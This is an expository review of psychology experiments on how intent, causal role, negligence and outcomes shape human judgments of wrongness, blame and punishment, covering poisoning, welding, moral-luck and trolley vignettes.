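# Evidence that human moral judgment depends on intent and causal structure as well as outcomes

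## The question, the terms and how moral judgments are measured

Moral judgment is the evaluation of acts as right or wrong and of people as guilty or innocent. Psychologists have found that adults rarely judge a harmful act by the harm alone. Adults also consider what the agent believed and wanted, whether the harm was part of the agent's plan, and how the agent contributed to the harm. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read short stories that differ in a chosen detail and then rate what the character did.

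In one of these stories, described by Young (2011) in *How We Read People's Moral Minds*, a woman named Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker and stops to pour coffee for them both. A container of powder nearby holds either sugar or poison. Grace believes it is sugar or believes it is poison, depending on the label, which may be wrong. She spoons some into the co-worker's cup, and the co-worker drinks it. The story has four versions, one for each combination of powder and belief.

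| The powder is | Grace believes it is | The co-worker | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | sugar | is fine | neutral act |
| poison | sugar | dies | accidental harm |
| sugar | poison | is fine | failed attempt |
| poison | poison | dies | intentional harm |

The outcome is the result of the action, here a death or an ordinary cup of coffee. Accidental harm is harm caused by an agent who neither expected nor wanted it. A failed attempt, which many papers call attempted harm, is an action that is meant to cause harm but causes none.

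Malle (2021) reports in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, that people usually rank the four cases in the order of the table, from least to most wrong or blameworthy. Most people think worse of Grace when she means to poison her co-worker but serves sugar than when she kills by mistake, whereas a ranking by outcome alone would make both deaths worse than both harmless cases. Tsoi and Young (2018) report in *Moral reasoning* that people often judge the failed attempt to be just as wrong as the successful one.

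The outcome still has some influence, since people rate the accident as worse than the neutral act even though Grace does the same thing with the same belief in both. This is an outcome effect, meaning a difference in judgment produced by the outcome when the agent's conduct and stated mental state are the same. But the comparison is flawed because Grace's belief is false in the accident and true in the neutral act, as Young, Nichols and Saxe (2010) pointed out in *Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck*. They therefore added "extra lucky" agents, who hold the same false belief but do no damage, as when the co-worker puts down the poisoned coffee and forgets to drink it. Participants blamed these agents too, and whether the belief was false affected blame more than whether the outcome was bad.

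Intent is the agent's relevant mental state. It has two parts, belief (the agent expects the harm) and desire (the agent wants it). The coffee story specifies only what Grace believes, not what she wants. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied the two independently in a story about a sculpture class. Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn the partner's hand or does not, and she either thinks the heat will travel down the metal or thinks the weld will hurt nobody. Cushman uses a cake to illustrate that the difference matters to ordinary moral thinking. A host who serves a cake believing it is poisonous does wrong even without wanting to hurt the guest, whereas a host who merely hopes it is poisonous, without believing it is, does not.

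Intent involves a plan as well as desires and expectations. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, describes the everyday idea of an intentional action as a small causal theory in which desires set a goal, beliefs connect possible actions to results, and the person forms a plan and carries it out. A means is an effect that the plan needs in order to reach its goal. A camp counsellor who blows a whistle at dawn to get everyone to breakfast wakes the campers as a means, because they have to be awake to come. A side effect is neither the goal nor a means to it, whether or not the agent foresaw it. Someone who mows the lawn at dawn to avoid the heat wakes people as a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if they stayed asleep.

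Causal role is how the agent contributed to the harm. When a vase breaks at a party, one guest may have knocked it over, another may have seen it tipping and done nothing, and a third may have jostled the person who hit it. These guests played different causal roles in the same outcome. A harm can also occur without the agent causing it. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, warns against confusing whether something bad happened with whether the agent caused it.

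### The shared-trace argument

A trace is the full observable sequence of events, including actions and outcomes but not mental states, as a perfect film of the scene would capture it. An outcome-only norm is a rule whose verdict depends only on the outcome, such as "an act is wrong if somebody dies of it". A trace-based norm may depend on anything in the trace, such as who moved first, how hard and with what result, but on nothing outside it. Outcome-only norms are therefore one kind of trace-based norm.

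Suppose that two cases, a and b, have the same trace. A trace-based norm computes its verdict from the trace, so it must give both cases the same verdict, whatever the formula. If people judge a and b differently, its verdict can match theirs in at most one case. With numerical ratings, the norm's two errors must add up to at least the gap between the two human ratings. More data about visible events cannot help, because those events are identical in both cases.

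The welding story fits this argument almost perfectly. In the versions that end in injury, Jenny welds the metal and her partner suffers a burn; only the sentences about what Jenny thinks and wants change. The coffee story fits less well because Grace's belief comes from a visible label, and a trace-based norm that took labels into account could distinguish the poisoner from the unlucky friend.

Ordinary life shares the weakness of the coffee story. As Guglielmo notes, experimenters state the agent's beliefs outright, whereas people outside the laboratory usually have to infer them, and they do so from things they can observe. Tsoi and Young describe an experiment by Kliemann and colleagues in which participants first played an investment game and then judged harmful acts, such as shrinking a roommate's sweater, that the other players had supposedly committed. Although the descriptions didn't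 mention mental states, participants rated the same acts as more intentional and more blameworthy when the culprit had played unfairly. A long enough trace may thus contain good evidence of intent. The argument works only for pairs of cases that share exactly the same trace, and the longer the trace, the fewer such pairs there are.

Evidence that people care about causal role counts against outcome-only norms but not against richer trace-based norms, because whether somebody pushed or merely stood by is usually visible. Evidence that people care about belief and desire when events are held fixed counts against both.

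"Misjudges" here means "disagrees with people", not "gets morality wrong". A utilitarian could accept every experiment on intent and still conclude that most people are confused. The psychologists mostly take no position on whether people's moral judgments are correct. Young and colleagues found that participants blame agents for false beliefs, but said they could not tell from their data whether this is sensible or a case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a fact was obvious all along. Young also leaves open whether there are moral truths independent of how people think about them.

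### Wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment

"Moral judgment" covers several questions, and the answers respond to different things. In the 2008 experiments, Cushman put four of them to separate groups of participants, each with a seven-point scale:

- Wrongness: "How wrong was [agent]'s behavior?", from "not at all" to "very much".
- Permissibility: "[Agent]'s behavior was", from "permissible" to "forbidden".
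- Blame: "How much blame does [agent] deserve?", from "none at all" to "very much".
- Punishment: "How much should [agent] be punished?", on the same scale as blame.

People judge whether an act is wrong or permissible, and they judge what blame or punishment the agent deserves. Malle thinks these two kinds of judgment differ fundamentally. On this account, people call intentional acts wrong, and they mostly talk about what is permissible before anyone has acted. Blame is broader because people also blame one another for things nobody meant to do, and consider whether the person could and should have prevented them. People naturally ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened, but "How wrong was what happened?" sounds so odd that Malle found no instance of it in a corpus of a billion words of English.

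Even wrongness and permissibility are not simple opposites. Malle and colleagues presented people with a dilemma in which someone can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several. In one group, 65% said that diverting the train was permissible. In a second group, 49% said it was morally wrong, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "morally wrong" just meant "not permissible".

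Some studies find the measures less distinct. Malle cites O'Hara and colleagues, who obtained very similar ratings whether they asked if violations were wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, who found no differences in average ratings among five such wordings. Malle suspects that rating scales and questions about finished acts encouraged participants to interpret all the questions alike. It is also unclear what it would mean for an accident to be "permissible", and participants asked this may answer a different question, about blame. Permissibility ratings of accidental harm therefore need more caution than those of failed attempts.

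Older studies often asked about "responsibility". Researchers have largely stopped doing this because, as Guglielmo explains, the word can mean that someone caused an event, had a duty, or deserves blame.

The choice of question helps explain an old disagreement. Researchers who followed the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget in studying how children's moral thinking matures typically asked whether a character had behaved badly, wrongly or naughtily. *The neural basis of belief encoding and integration in moral judgment* (Young and Saxe, 2008) describes one of Piaget's comparisons. One person tries to give a traveller good directions but accidentally sends him the wrong way. Another tries to mislead a traveller but accidentally sends him to the right place. Five-year-olds judge the first person to be worse, while older children and adults rely much more on what the person believed. Researchers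 in this tradition concluded that intent dominates mature moral judgment and that a bad intention is enough for condemnation even when no harm follows.

Attribution theorists study how people explain behavior and assign responsibility for it. Their work builds on a 1958 book by the psychologist Fritz Heider, and they have usually asked about blame, responsibility and punishment. In their models, a person first works out who caused the harm and only then considers that agent's state of mind. On this view, people don't blame an agent who caused no harm, even if the agent was malicious.

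Cushman illustrates how both could seem right with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar. Hal hits a tree. Peter hits and kills a girl. Massachusetts would fine Hal $250 and send Peter to prison for at least two and a half years. The two men seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet few people would give them the same punishment. Piaget's followers asked how wrongly someone had behaved, while the attribution theorists asked something closer to how much punishment he deserved. When Cushman asked people both kinds of question about the same stories, the outcome affected their judgments of blame and punishment much more than their judgments of wrongness and permissibility.

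### Stories, designs and effect sizes

Psychologists call a short story of this kind a vignette. The researcher writes one text and varies certain details between versions. Young and Saxe built theirs from four parts: background that never changes, a fact that foreshadows the outcome (the powder is poison), the agent's belief, and finally the action and its result. Because everything else stays the same, researchers can attribute a difference in average ratings between versions to the detail that changed.

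In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, had 241 people each judge a single story about either an intentional or an accidental violation. Participants couldn't compare versions to guess the experimenters' aim, but people use rating scales differently, which adds noise. A within-subjects design avoids this problem by comparing each participant's responses across all the conditions. It needs fewer people, but they may notice what is varying and respond to the contrast. The 2008 *Crime and punishment* experiments combined the two designs. Eight settings and eight combinations of factors yielded 64 stories, and each person read eight of them, covering every setting and every combination once. The type of question varied between subjects, with 160 people answering each type.

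The first of three statistics that recur in this literature is the share of variability. It is the proportion of the variation in stories' average ratings (the sum of squared deviations from their overall mean) that goes with each factor. In Cushman's wrongness ratings, the outcome accounted for 3% of the variability within a setting, but its partial eta squared in the same analysis was .54. The figures differ because partial eta squared divides a factor's sum of squares by that sum plus error, leaving out whatever the other factors explain. A small but very consistent influence can therefore have a high partial eta squared, and a reader who takes .54 for a share of variability will overestimate the outcome's influence many times over.

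Cushman calculated the shares from each story's average rating, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. The shares therefore describe how stories differ, and they don't show how well one could predict a single person's answer. They also depend on which stories are used, and outcomes would probably have a larger share in a set where they ranged from a scratch to a massacre.

The standardized mean difference (d) is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread within a group. In a 2011 experiment by Young and Saxe, people rated the wrongness of intentional harm at 6.68 out of 7 on average, and accidental harm at 2.05. If the standard deviation in each group were 1.5, d would be 4.63 / 1.5, or about 3.1. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this would be a very large difference.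 With bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group.

The odds ratio suits yes-or-no answers. The odds of a "yes" are the proportion who say yes divided by the proportion who say no. If 80% of participants call one version wrong and 50% call another wrong, the odds are 4 and 1, and the odds ratio is 4. Participants were 1.6 times as likely to call the first version wrong (80% divided by 50%), not four times as likely. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the versions.

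## Experiments that vary belief, desire and outcome independently

The welding story from Cushman's 2008 experiments varies whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she expects to, and whether the partner is burned or happens to let go in time. Each of these three factors has two options, so the story has eight versions. The seven other stories, including one at a carnival and one at a dentist's office, vary in the same way.

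In one strange version, Jenny wants to burn her partner and thinks that welding won't do it, but it does. In another, she expects welding to burn her partner and doesn't want it to, but welds anyway. These versions are useful because belief and desire usually go together in ordinary life, so a study of ordinary cases could not separate their effects.

The table shows how much of the variation in the stories' average ratings each factor explained. Interactions and random error accounted for the rest, roughly 10% to 15% for each question.

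| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief accounted for the largest share of the variability in answers to every question. Participants thought it worse for Jenny to weld when she expected a burn she didn't want than when she hoped for a burn she didn't expect. Desire affected punishment more than blame. The outcome hardly affected wrongness or permissibility but accounted for about a fifth of the variability in blame and punishment. Blame and wrongness differed most when Jenny meant to burn her partner but the partner let go, because the escape reduced blame more than wrongness. In the accidents, the burn raised blame more than wrongness.

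The outcome's share was almost the same for punishment as for blame, so an ambiguity in the word "blame" can't explain this pattern. Some participants might have taken "blame" to mean only "cause", as people do when they blame the rain for a cancelled picnic, but "punishment" has no purely causal meaning.

Given the shares, a norm based only on outcomes could explain at most 3% of the variability in wrongness judgments and 22% in blame judgments for these stories, whatever weight it gave to a burn. The rest of the variability is between versions with the same outcome.

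### Why additive effects were a surprise

The three factors had nearly additive effects, so expecting the burn raised blame by about the same amount whether or not the burn happened. Jenny's beliefs made a difference even when her partner was unhurt, which would not happen if people blamed only those who have caused harm, as the attribution theorists held.

A strict rule of this kind would produce a large statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor would depend on another. Suppose people gave Jenny one unit of blame if she expected the burn and it happened, and none otherwise. Belief, outcome and the interaction between them would each account for a third of the variability across the four combinations of belief and outcome. In Cushman's blame ratings, the interaction between belief and outcome was not statistically significant, and the two significant interactions each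 accounted for less than 0.1% of the variability. With only eight stories, the analysis could have missed a small interaction, but it is very unlikely to have missed one that accounted for a third of the variability.

Participants blamed people who tried to cause harm and failed. They also gave a little blame to people who caused harm without expecting or wanting it. In these stories, neither harm nor intent was necessary for blame.

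Cushman proposed a two-process model to explain the results. In the causal process, people start from a harmful outcome, identify who caused it and condemn that person. In the mental-state process, they start from the action and condemn an agent who expected harm or, to a lesser extent, wanted it. In this model, judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend only on the mental-state process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. The two processes can conflict. In an accident, for instance, the causal process leads people to condemn Jenny, while the mental-state process leads them to excuse her. Single-process theories hold instead that people first combine cause and intent into one finding, such as "she burned him on purpose", and only then condemn.

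Additive ratings fit the two-process model but don't prove it, because a single process that added up the bad features of a case would produce them too. Cushman found more direct evidence of competition between the two processes in further experiments in which the intended harm occurs through some other cause.

### The rival account: inferred negligence

Negligence is a failure to take due care or to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, argue that it explains most of what looks like an effect of outcomes on judgments of accidents. In their view, perceived negligence strongly affects these judgments, and people assume negligence when a story doesn't mention it, especially when the result is worse. Readers who learn that Jenny burned her partner by mistake may think that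 she should have asked the teacher about the danger or told her partner to wear welding gloves. They have less reason to think so in the version where the partner lets go.

The two accounts give competing explanations of why a bad outcome makes people judge an accident more harshly. On Cushman's model, people hold the outcome itself against whoever caused it, whereas on the negligence account they treat it mainly as a sign of carelessness. But negligence can't easily explain the whole pattern in the welding story. When Jenny wants and expects to burn her partner, her carefulness isn't in question, yet people still blamed her less when her partner luckily escaped injury.

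In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested them with a story about a bath. Anna fills the tub, tells her two-year-old son to stand near it and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. She comes back to find him dead in the water. Beth does the same and finds her son where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people in the United States each read about one of the mothers. In another, 95 people read about both, always Anna first, and rated each. The table gives the effect of the outcome in both designs as a standardized mean difference (d), and the proportion of people in the second experiment who rated both mothers the same.

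| Question | d, each person rates one mother | d, each person rates both | Same rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The outcome effects shrank when the same person judged both cases, and most people then treated the mothers alike. More than a third of participants, however, still distinguished between them on punishment. Results were similar for a second story, in which a toymaker doesn't test the paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead. In one version the paint is safe, and in the other three children die of lead poisoning. Of 320 people who rated both versions, 89% gave the toymakers the same rating for wrongness and 83% for blame, but only 55% for punishment.

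Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases in which people judge an agent by results outside the agent's control. Kneer and Machery conclude that most people, on reflection, don't judge an unlucky agent more harshly than a lucky one, at least about wrongness and blame, although philosophers often assume they do. When Kneer and Machery asked in general terms about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind but get different results by chance, 83% of participants agreed that both are equally blameworthy, and 64% that both deserve equal punishment. Some participants may have given matching answers because the paired stories made inconsistency obvious. Kneer and Machery also point out that people rarely see the lucky counterpart of an unlucky agent in everyday life, so ratings of single cases are the better guide to ordinary judgments.

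To find out why the outcome matters in single cases, Kneer and Machery had 566 people read about one mother, rate either wrongness or punishment, and then answer questions about what she knew and should have known. The average estimate of the probability of an accident was 59% among those who read about Anna and 47% among those who read about Beth. Anna's readers also agreed more strongly that she should have thought an accident likely (5.72 against 5.18 out of 7). The death thus changed how risky people thought the situation was and how careful they thought she should have been, but it did not significantly increase how much they thought she knew about the danger.

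Kneer and Machery regard this as hindsight bias. People who know that the child drowned overestimate how likely the drowning was beforehand, and so overestimate the mother's negligence. They also describe a more charitable reading, on which an accident is real evidence that the situation was dangerous. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) tried three ways to weaken the bias and its influence on judgments of guilt, with mixed success.

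A mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Kneer and Machery ran one on ratings from 254 people who had each read one version of the toymaker story. The children's deaths had a very large effect on punishment (d = 1.07) and smaller effects on wrongness (0.36) and blame (0.33). After the researchers controlled for perceived probability and negligence, the effects on wrongness and blame were no longer significant, but the effect on punishment remained. In the bath story, some direct effect on wrongness also seemed to remain.

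Mediation analysis can't establish which judgment came first. In these experiments, participants rated negligence after judging the agent, so people who already condemned Anna may have called her careless to justify condemning her. The psychologist Mark Alicke and colleagues have long held that people often blame first and find reasons afterwards.

### Varying negligence directly

A stronger test varies the agent's carelessness in the story itself. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, did this with a story that Martin and Cushman had used a few years earlier. Cynthia is driving home with her two brothers when the younger one asks her to drive through a huge pile of leaves at the side of the road, and she does. In one ending, the pile hides sticks. In the other, it hides two children, and the car kills them. In the original experiment, 94% of participants wanted to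 punish Cynthia for killing the children, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison, while 85% assigned no punishment when she hit only sticks.

Nobes and Martin gave 343 people either the original text or a version that made clear whether Cynthia was negligent, reckless or neither. When a negligent or reckless Cynthia killed the children, 80% of readers wanted to jail her for at least a few weeks. The figure fell to 34% when she killed them without being negligent, and to 5% when she was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks. In a second study with 341 people, which left out the reckless version, the figures were 83%, 18% and zero.

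Severe punishment thus required both negligence and harm, which looks like the interaction that Cushman didn't find. The characters' mental states probably explain the difference. Some of Cushman's characters try to burn or poison somebody, and people want to punish them even if nobody is hurt. Cynthia is reckless at worst, and few people want to jail someone for recklessness that hurts nobody.

In the first study, the outcome affected blame much less than punishment. The children's deaths raised punishment by 5.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and 4.54 points of this remained after Nobes and Martin controlled for perceived negligence, causal responsibility and intent. The deaths raised blame by only 0.94 points. With the same controls, that increase fell to 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the second study, wrongness also depended much more on negligence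 than on the outcome.

The original text does not specify how carefully Cynthia was driving. Participants who read it blamed her about as much as those who read that she was negligent, and much more than those who read that she was not. This supports the suggestion that readers of the welding story assumed carelessness that the story didn't mention, and it means that readers may not see the agent in an "innocent accident" story as innocent.

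Results are less consistent for another story, which Nobes and colleagues took from earlier research. Peter Garmess hears noises upstairs in a house that should be empty. He gets a gun, sees a shadow move in his daughter's bedroom and kills the man inside, who turns out to be either a burglar or an innocent friend of the family. In 1989 Alicke and Davis found that blame rose from 3.61 to 5.78 out of 10 when the victim was innocent. Enzle and Hawkins replaced the gun with a baseball bat, to make Garmess seem less negligent, and the effect disappeared. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis found the effect with both weapons. Nobes and colleagues tested 300 people and found a stronger effect with the bat than with the gun, the opposite of Enzle and Hawkins's result.

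They then sharpened the contrasts in an experiment with 241 people, in which Garmess was armed or unarmed and the suspected intruder was harmed or unharmed. The outcome now had a strong direct effect on punishment, but it affected blame and wrongness mainly through perceived negligence. This agrees with the bath, toymaker and leaf-pile studies, although the details of the Garmess story clearly matter.

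Cushman's model therefore fits punishment well, because a bad outcome still affects punishment after researchers control for perceived negligence. The model fits blame less well, because blame resembled wrongness more than punishment in the later studies. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Cushman asked how much "blame" someone deserves, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" Anna was "for leaving her son alone", which directs attention to her conduct and away from the death. Cushman pointed out this difference to them, and they report that unpublished findings by several researchers also suggest that "blame" is more sensitive to outcomes than "blameworthy".

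The negligence account does little to help an outcome-only norm, which would have to treat careful and careless drivers alike whenever they killed the same two children. A trace-based norm could distinguish many negligent accidents from unavoidable ones, because speeding and failing to look are often visible and a film could show them.

### Harm and impurity

Poisoning and burning are harms, and intent might matter less for other kinds of wrong. Some psychologists place incest and eating taboo foods in a separate moral domain called purity. Sweetman and McManus (2026) write in *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* that if intent matters less when people judge impure acts, this would be evidence that the moral mind consists of separate systems for separate kinds of wrong.

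Young and Saxe reported such a reduction in 2011. Their participants rated accidental harm 4.6 points less wrong than intentional harm on a seven-point scale. The gap between knowingly and unknowingly sleeping with a relative was 1.8 points (6.03 against 4.24), and the gap for eating dog meat or drinking urine was 1.0 (6.29 against 5.28). Participants judged the deliberate versions of all these acts similarly, so the gaps differed because they judged the accidental versions differently.

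Failed attempts showed the reverse. Trying and failing to harm someone scored 6.00, while sleeping with a stranger wrongly believed to be a sibling scored 4.20. The incest score rose to 5.65 when the partner really was a sibling but a fire alarm interrupted the couple. Young and Saxe concluded that judgments of incest depend partly on how close the act comes to actual incest. For harm, it made no difference whether a mistaken belief or an interruption caused the attempt to fail.

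They also tested other explanations. Participants might doubt that anyone could commit incest unknowingly, so separate groups of 80 people rated the agent's control, knowledge and intent, and how upsetting the stories were. Harm and incest did not differ significantly on any of these ratings, but only about 20 people read each version, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences. Another group rated both disgust and wrongness, and found accidental impurity less wrong than deliberate impurity but not significantly less disgusting, so their wrongness ratings were not simply reports of disgust.

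Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020) argued in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations* that the evidence for a special purity domain had several weaknesses, and they tested the claim again. Part of their work was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the design before they collected the data. When they gave matching information about intent for harmful and impure acts, the difference between the domains did not appear, and intent strongly affected the perceived wrongness of both kinds of act.

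A poisoning and an act of incest differ in many ways apart from purity. The poisoning has an unwilling victim and the incest may not, and readers may find one kind of mistake easier to believe than the other. Young and Saxe used only two harm stories and four purity stories, so the details of a single plot could have strongly influenced the results. The smaller effect of intent they found for purity violations may therefore be due more to those particular stories than to impurity in general. The disagreement is about how much intent matters. Even in Young and Saxe's data, participants judged people who committed incest by mistake less harshly than people who did so knowingly.

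### Judging accidents while distracted

Excusing an accident takes more mental effort than condemning it. Psychologists show this by imposing cognitive load, which means giving people a second task that occupies their attention while they judge. Buon and colleagues (2013), in *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations*, showed participants animated cartoons in which one character harms another by accident. Participants judged the character leniently when they had no other task, but harshly when they were also working on a difficult one, because they gave the character's harmless intention less weight than its role in causing the harm.

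The second task did not impair participants' ability to detect intentions any more than their ability to detect who caused what. The distracted participants apparently understood that the harm was accidental but made less use of that fact when judging it.

In *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent-Based Moral Judgment*, Martin, Buon and Cushman (2021) compared this shift with how children's judgments change as they grow up. Load made adults judge accidents more harshly, as young children do, but did not change their judgments of failed attempts. It affected judgments of wrongness but not of deserved punishment.

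The asymmetry between accidents and failed attempts makes sense if accidents create a conflict between the person's innocent state of mind and the visible injury they caused. A failed attempt creates no such conflict because there is no injury. This fits Cushman's idea of two competing processes, but it also fits a simpler account in which people notice harm first and need time and attention to correct their initial reaction.

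In *Mental states*, a review of when intent matters, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) cite further evidence that people who reason better or think more deliberately are more willing to forgive accidents. They suggest that such people either recognize innocent intentions more easily or are better at considering them together with the outcome.

### What stated mental states can and cannot show

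When two versions of the welding story differ only in the sentences about Jenny's mind, those sentences must have caused any difference in ratings. Separating the effects of belief and desire is harder because, as Cushman acknowledges, readers may have inferred each from the other. Someone who reads that Jenny expects to burn her partner and welds anyway may conclude that she wants to, or at least doesn't care, even though the text denies the wish. Some of the 62% associated with belief in the wrongness ratings may therefore reflect what readers concluded about her motives. It is much safer to conclude that belief and desire together outweigh the outcome than that belief matters three times as much as desire.

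Readers may also distrust the account they are given. The original text presented events as Peter Garmess recounted them, and he had reasons to lie because he had just killed somebody. Nobes and colleagues gave half of their first sample that version and the other half a text that presented the same events as fact. On average, the two groups judged him about equally severely, so distrust of his testimony probably does not explain the earlier results.

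The welding story also states plainly that Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, which is a very strong signal of intent, while the injury is only moderate. The leaf-pile story suggests how much a worse outcome can matter, since the deaths of two children had an enormous effect on the punishment of a driver who meant no harm.

Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues note that interpreting real clues to intent, such as timing and facial expression, probably takes more effort than reading a sentence that states the intent. Distracted people rely less on intent when they judge accidents, so short stories may exaggerate how much an innocent intention reduces blame when the observer is busy or distracted.

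## Trolley experiments: harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Trolley experiments keep the outcome the same in every version, unlike the welding story, where the burn happens only in some versions. A runaway train or trolley is heading for five people, and to save them, the agent does something that he or she expects will kill one other person. The versions differ in how the death fits into the agent's plan and in what the agent physically does. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced dilemmas of this kind in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed them before psychologists turned them into vignettes. Four cases are especially important.

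In Switch, a train is heading towards five people when its driver faints. Denise, a passenger, can turn the train onto a side track, where there is one person.

Footbridge has only one track, and a bridge crosses it between the train and the five people. Frank is standing on the bridge beside a large man with a backpack. If Frank shoves the man off, the man's body will stop the train.

In Loop, the side track curves back to rejoin the main track just before the five people. A heavy man is standing on the curve. Ned can throw a switch that sends the train round the curve, where it will hit the man and slow down enough for the five to escape. If the man weren't there, the train would go round the curve and hit the five anyway.

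Man-in-Front has the same tracks as Loop, but a heavy object is on the curve and the man is standing in front of it. If Oscar throws the switch, the train will kill the man and then hit the object, which will slow the train.

| Case | What the agent does | What saves the five | The one death is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | turns the train | the train leaves their track | a side effect |
| Footbridge | shoves a man | the man's body | a means |
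| Loop | throws a switch | the man's body | a means |
| Man-in-Front | throws a switch | a heavy object behind the man | a side effect |

If the one person vanished just before the agent acted, Denise's and Oscar's plans would still work, but Frank's and Ned's would fail.

One person dies and five live in each of the four cases, so the verdict must be the same for all of them under a norm based only on outcomes. The verdicts can differ under a trace-based norm, because a film of the events would show both the shove and the heavy object.

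### The principle of double effect

Moral philosophers have long distinguished between causing harm as a means and causing it as a side effect. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend to save their own lives and not to kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, later Catholic writers developed this into a principle with four conditions. Someone may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if:

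- the act itself is good or at least neutral;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not what produces the good one;
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One wants to kill civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The other wants to destroy a military target and knows that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. The principle condemns the first pilot and may permit the second. If both drop the same bombs on the same place, they share a trace, and no trace-based norm could distinguish them. Loop and Man-in-Front have nearly the same trace, but only one of them has an object behind the man.

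The principle permits harm as a side effect only when the good achieved is important enough to justify it. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the death is only a side effect, because relieving that pain doesn't justify killing the patient.

Experiments mostly test whether people's judgments follow a narrower principle, which Feltz and May (2017) call the Means Principle in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*. It holds that, other things being equal, causing a bad outcome as a means to a good goal is worse, or harder to justify, than causing the same outcome as a side effect. People's judgments could follow this principle even if most people permitted both acts, or neither.

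It is hard to say what counts as a means. Frank needs the man's body to stop the train, but he doesn't need the man to die. Strictly speaking, the death is then a side effect of using the man as a brake, and the principle would apply to Frank in the same way as to Denise. *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) compares several philosophers' answers to this problem. Some argue that being hit by a train is so closely tied to being hurt that nobody can intend one without intending the other. Warren Quinn instead asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the plan and that the agent knows will harm the victim. This is true of Frank and Ned but not of Denise and Oscar. Psychologists who write about "harm as a means" generally include cases like Frank's and Ned's, whether or not the plan strictly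 requires the injury.

### How people judge the four cases

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, showed the four cases to visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, most of them from English-speaking countries. They answered yes or no to whether the act was "morally permissible". The researchers compared only answers to the first scenario each person saw, so that earlier cases couldn't influence the results.

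Of these respondents, 89% judged it permissible for Denise to turn the train in Switch, but 11% judged it permissible for Frank to shove the man in Footbridge. The difference was much smaller in the other pair, where 72% judged it permissible for Oscar to throw the switch in Man-in-Front and 56% for Ned to do so in Loop. The odds ratio is about 65 for Switch against Footbridge and about 2 for Man-in-Front against Loop.

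The contrast between Switch and Footbridge doesn't isolate the victim's role in the plan. Frank has to push somebody, and he creates a new danger for a man who was safe on a bridge, whereas Denise redirects an existing danger without pushing anyone. Either difference might explain why people object to what Frank does. Comparing Ned with Oscar better isolates the victim's role, because both throw a switch to redirect an existing danger, on the same tracks and with the same numbers of lives at stake. The gap between Ned and Oscar is 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank.

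The smaller gap was still consistent. Man-in-Front received more approval than Loop in all 16 demographic groups large enough to test, including people with and without exposure to moral philosophy. But the gap almost disappeared when the same people judged both cases in one session. Only 5.8% of them gave different answers, perhaps because the two texts looked so similar.

Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the two cases and asked them about the other an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33% permitted Man-in-Front and rejected Loop. This figure probably overstates how many people draw the distinction, because the researchers had contacted only people whose first answer fitted this pattern, and some people would have changed their minds over five months regardless of the second case.

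### Failures to replicate the cleaner comparison

Later experiments did not always find a difference between Loop and Man-in-Front. Zimmerman found none in 2013, and neither did May in an unpublished experiment, although John Mikhail, a legal scholar and one of Hauser's co-authors, had found one in earlier research. Feltz and May report the proportion of participants in each study who judged the act permissible.

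| Study | Loop | Man-in-Front |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |

Approval of Loop ranges from 48% to 89% across studies, a much wider spread than the gap between the two cases in any single study. Differences in wording or participants therefore seem to affect approval more than whether the man's death is a means.

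An experiment by May found no difference between the cases, but it was too small to contradict the result of Hauser and colleagues, who found an odds ratio of 2. Feltz and May's analysis implies that the 95% confidence interval for May's odds ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.4 to 2.6, which includes 2.

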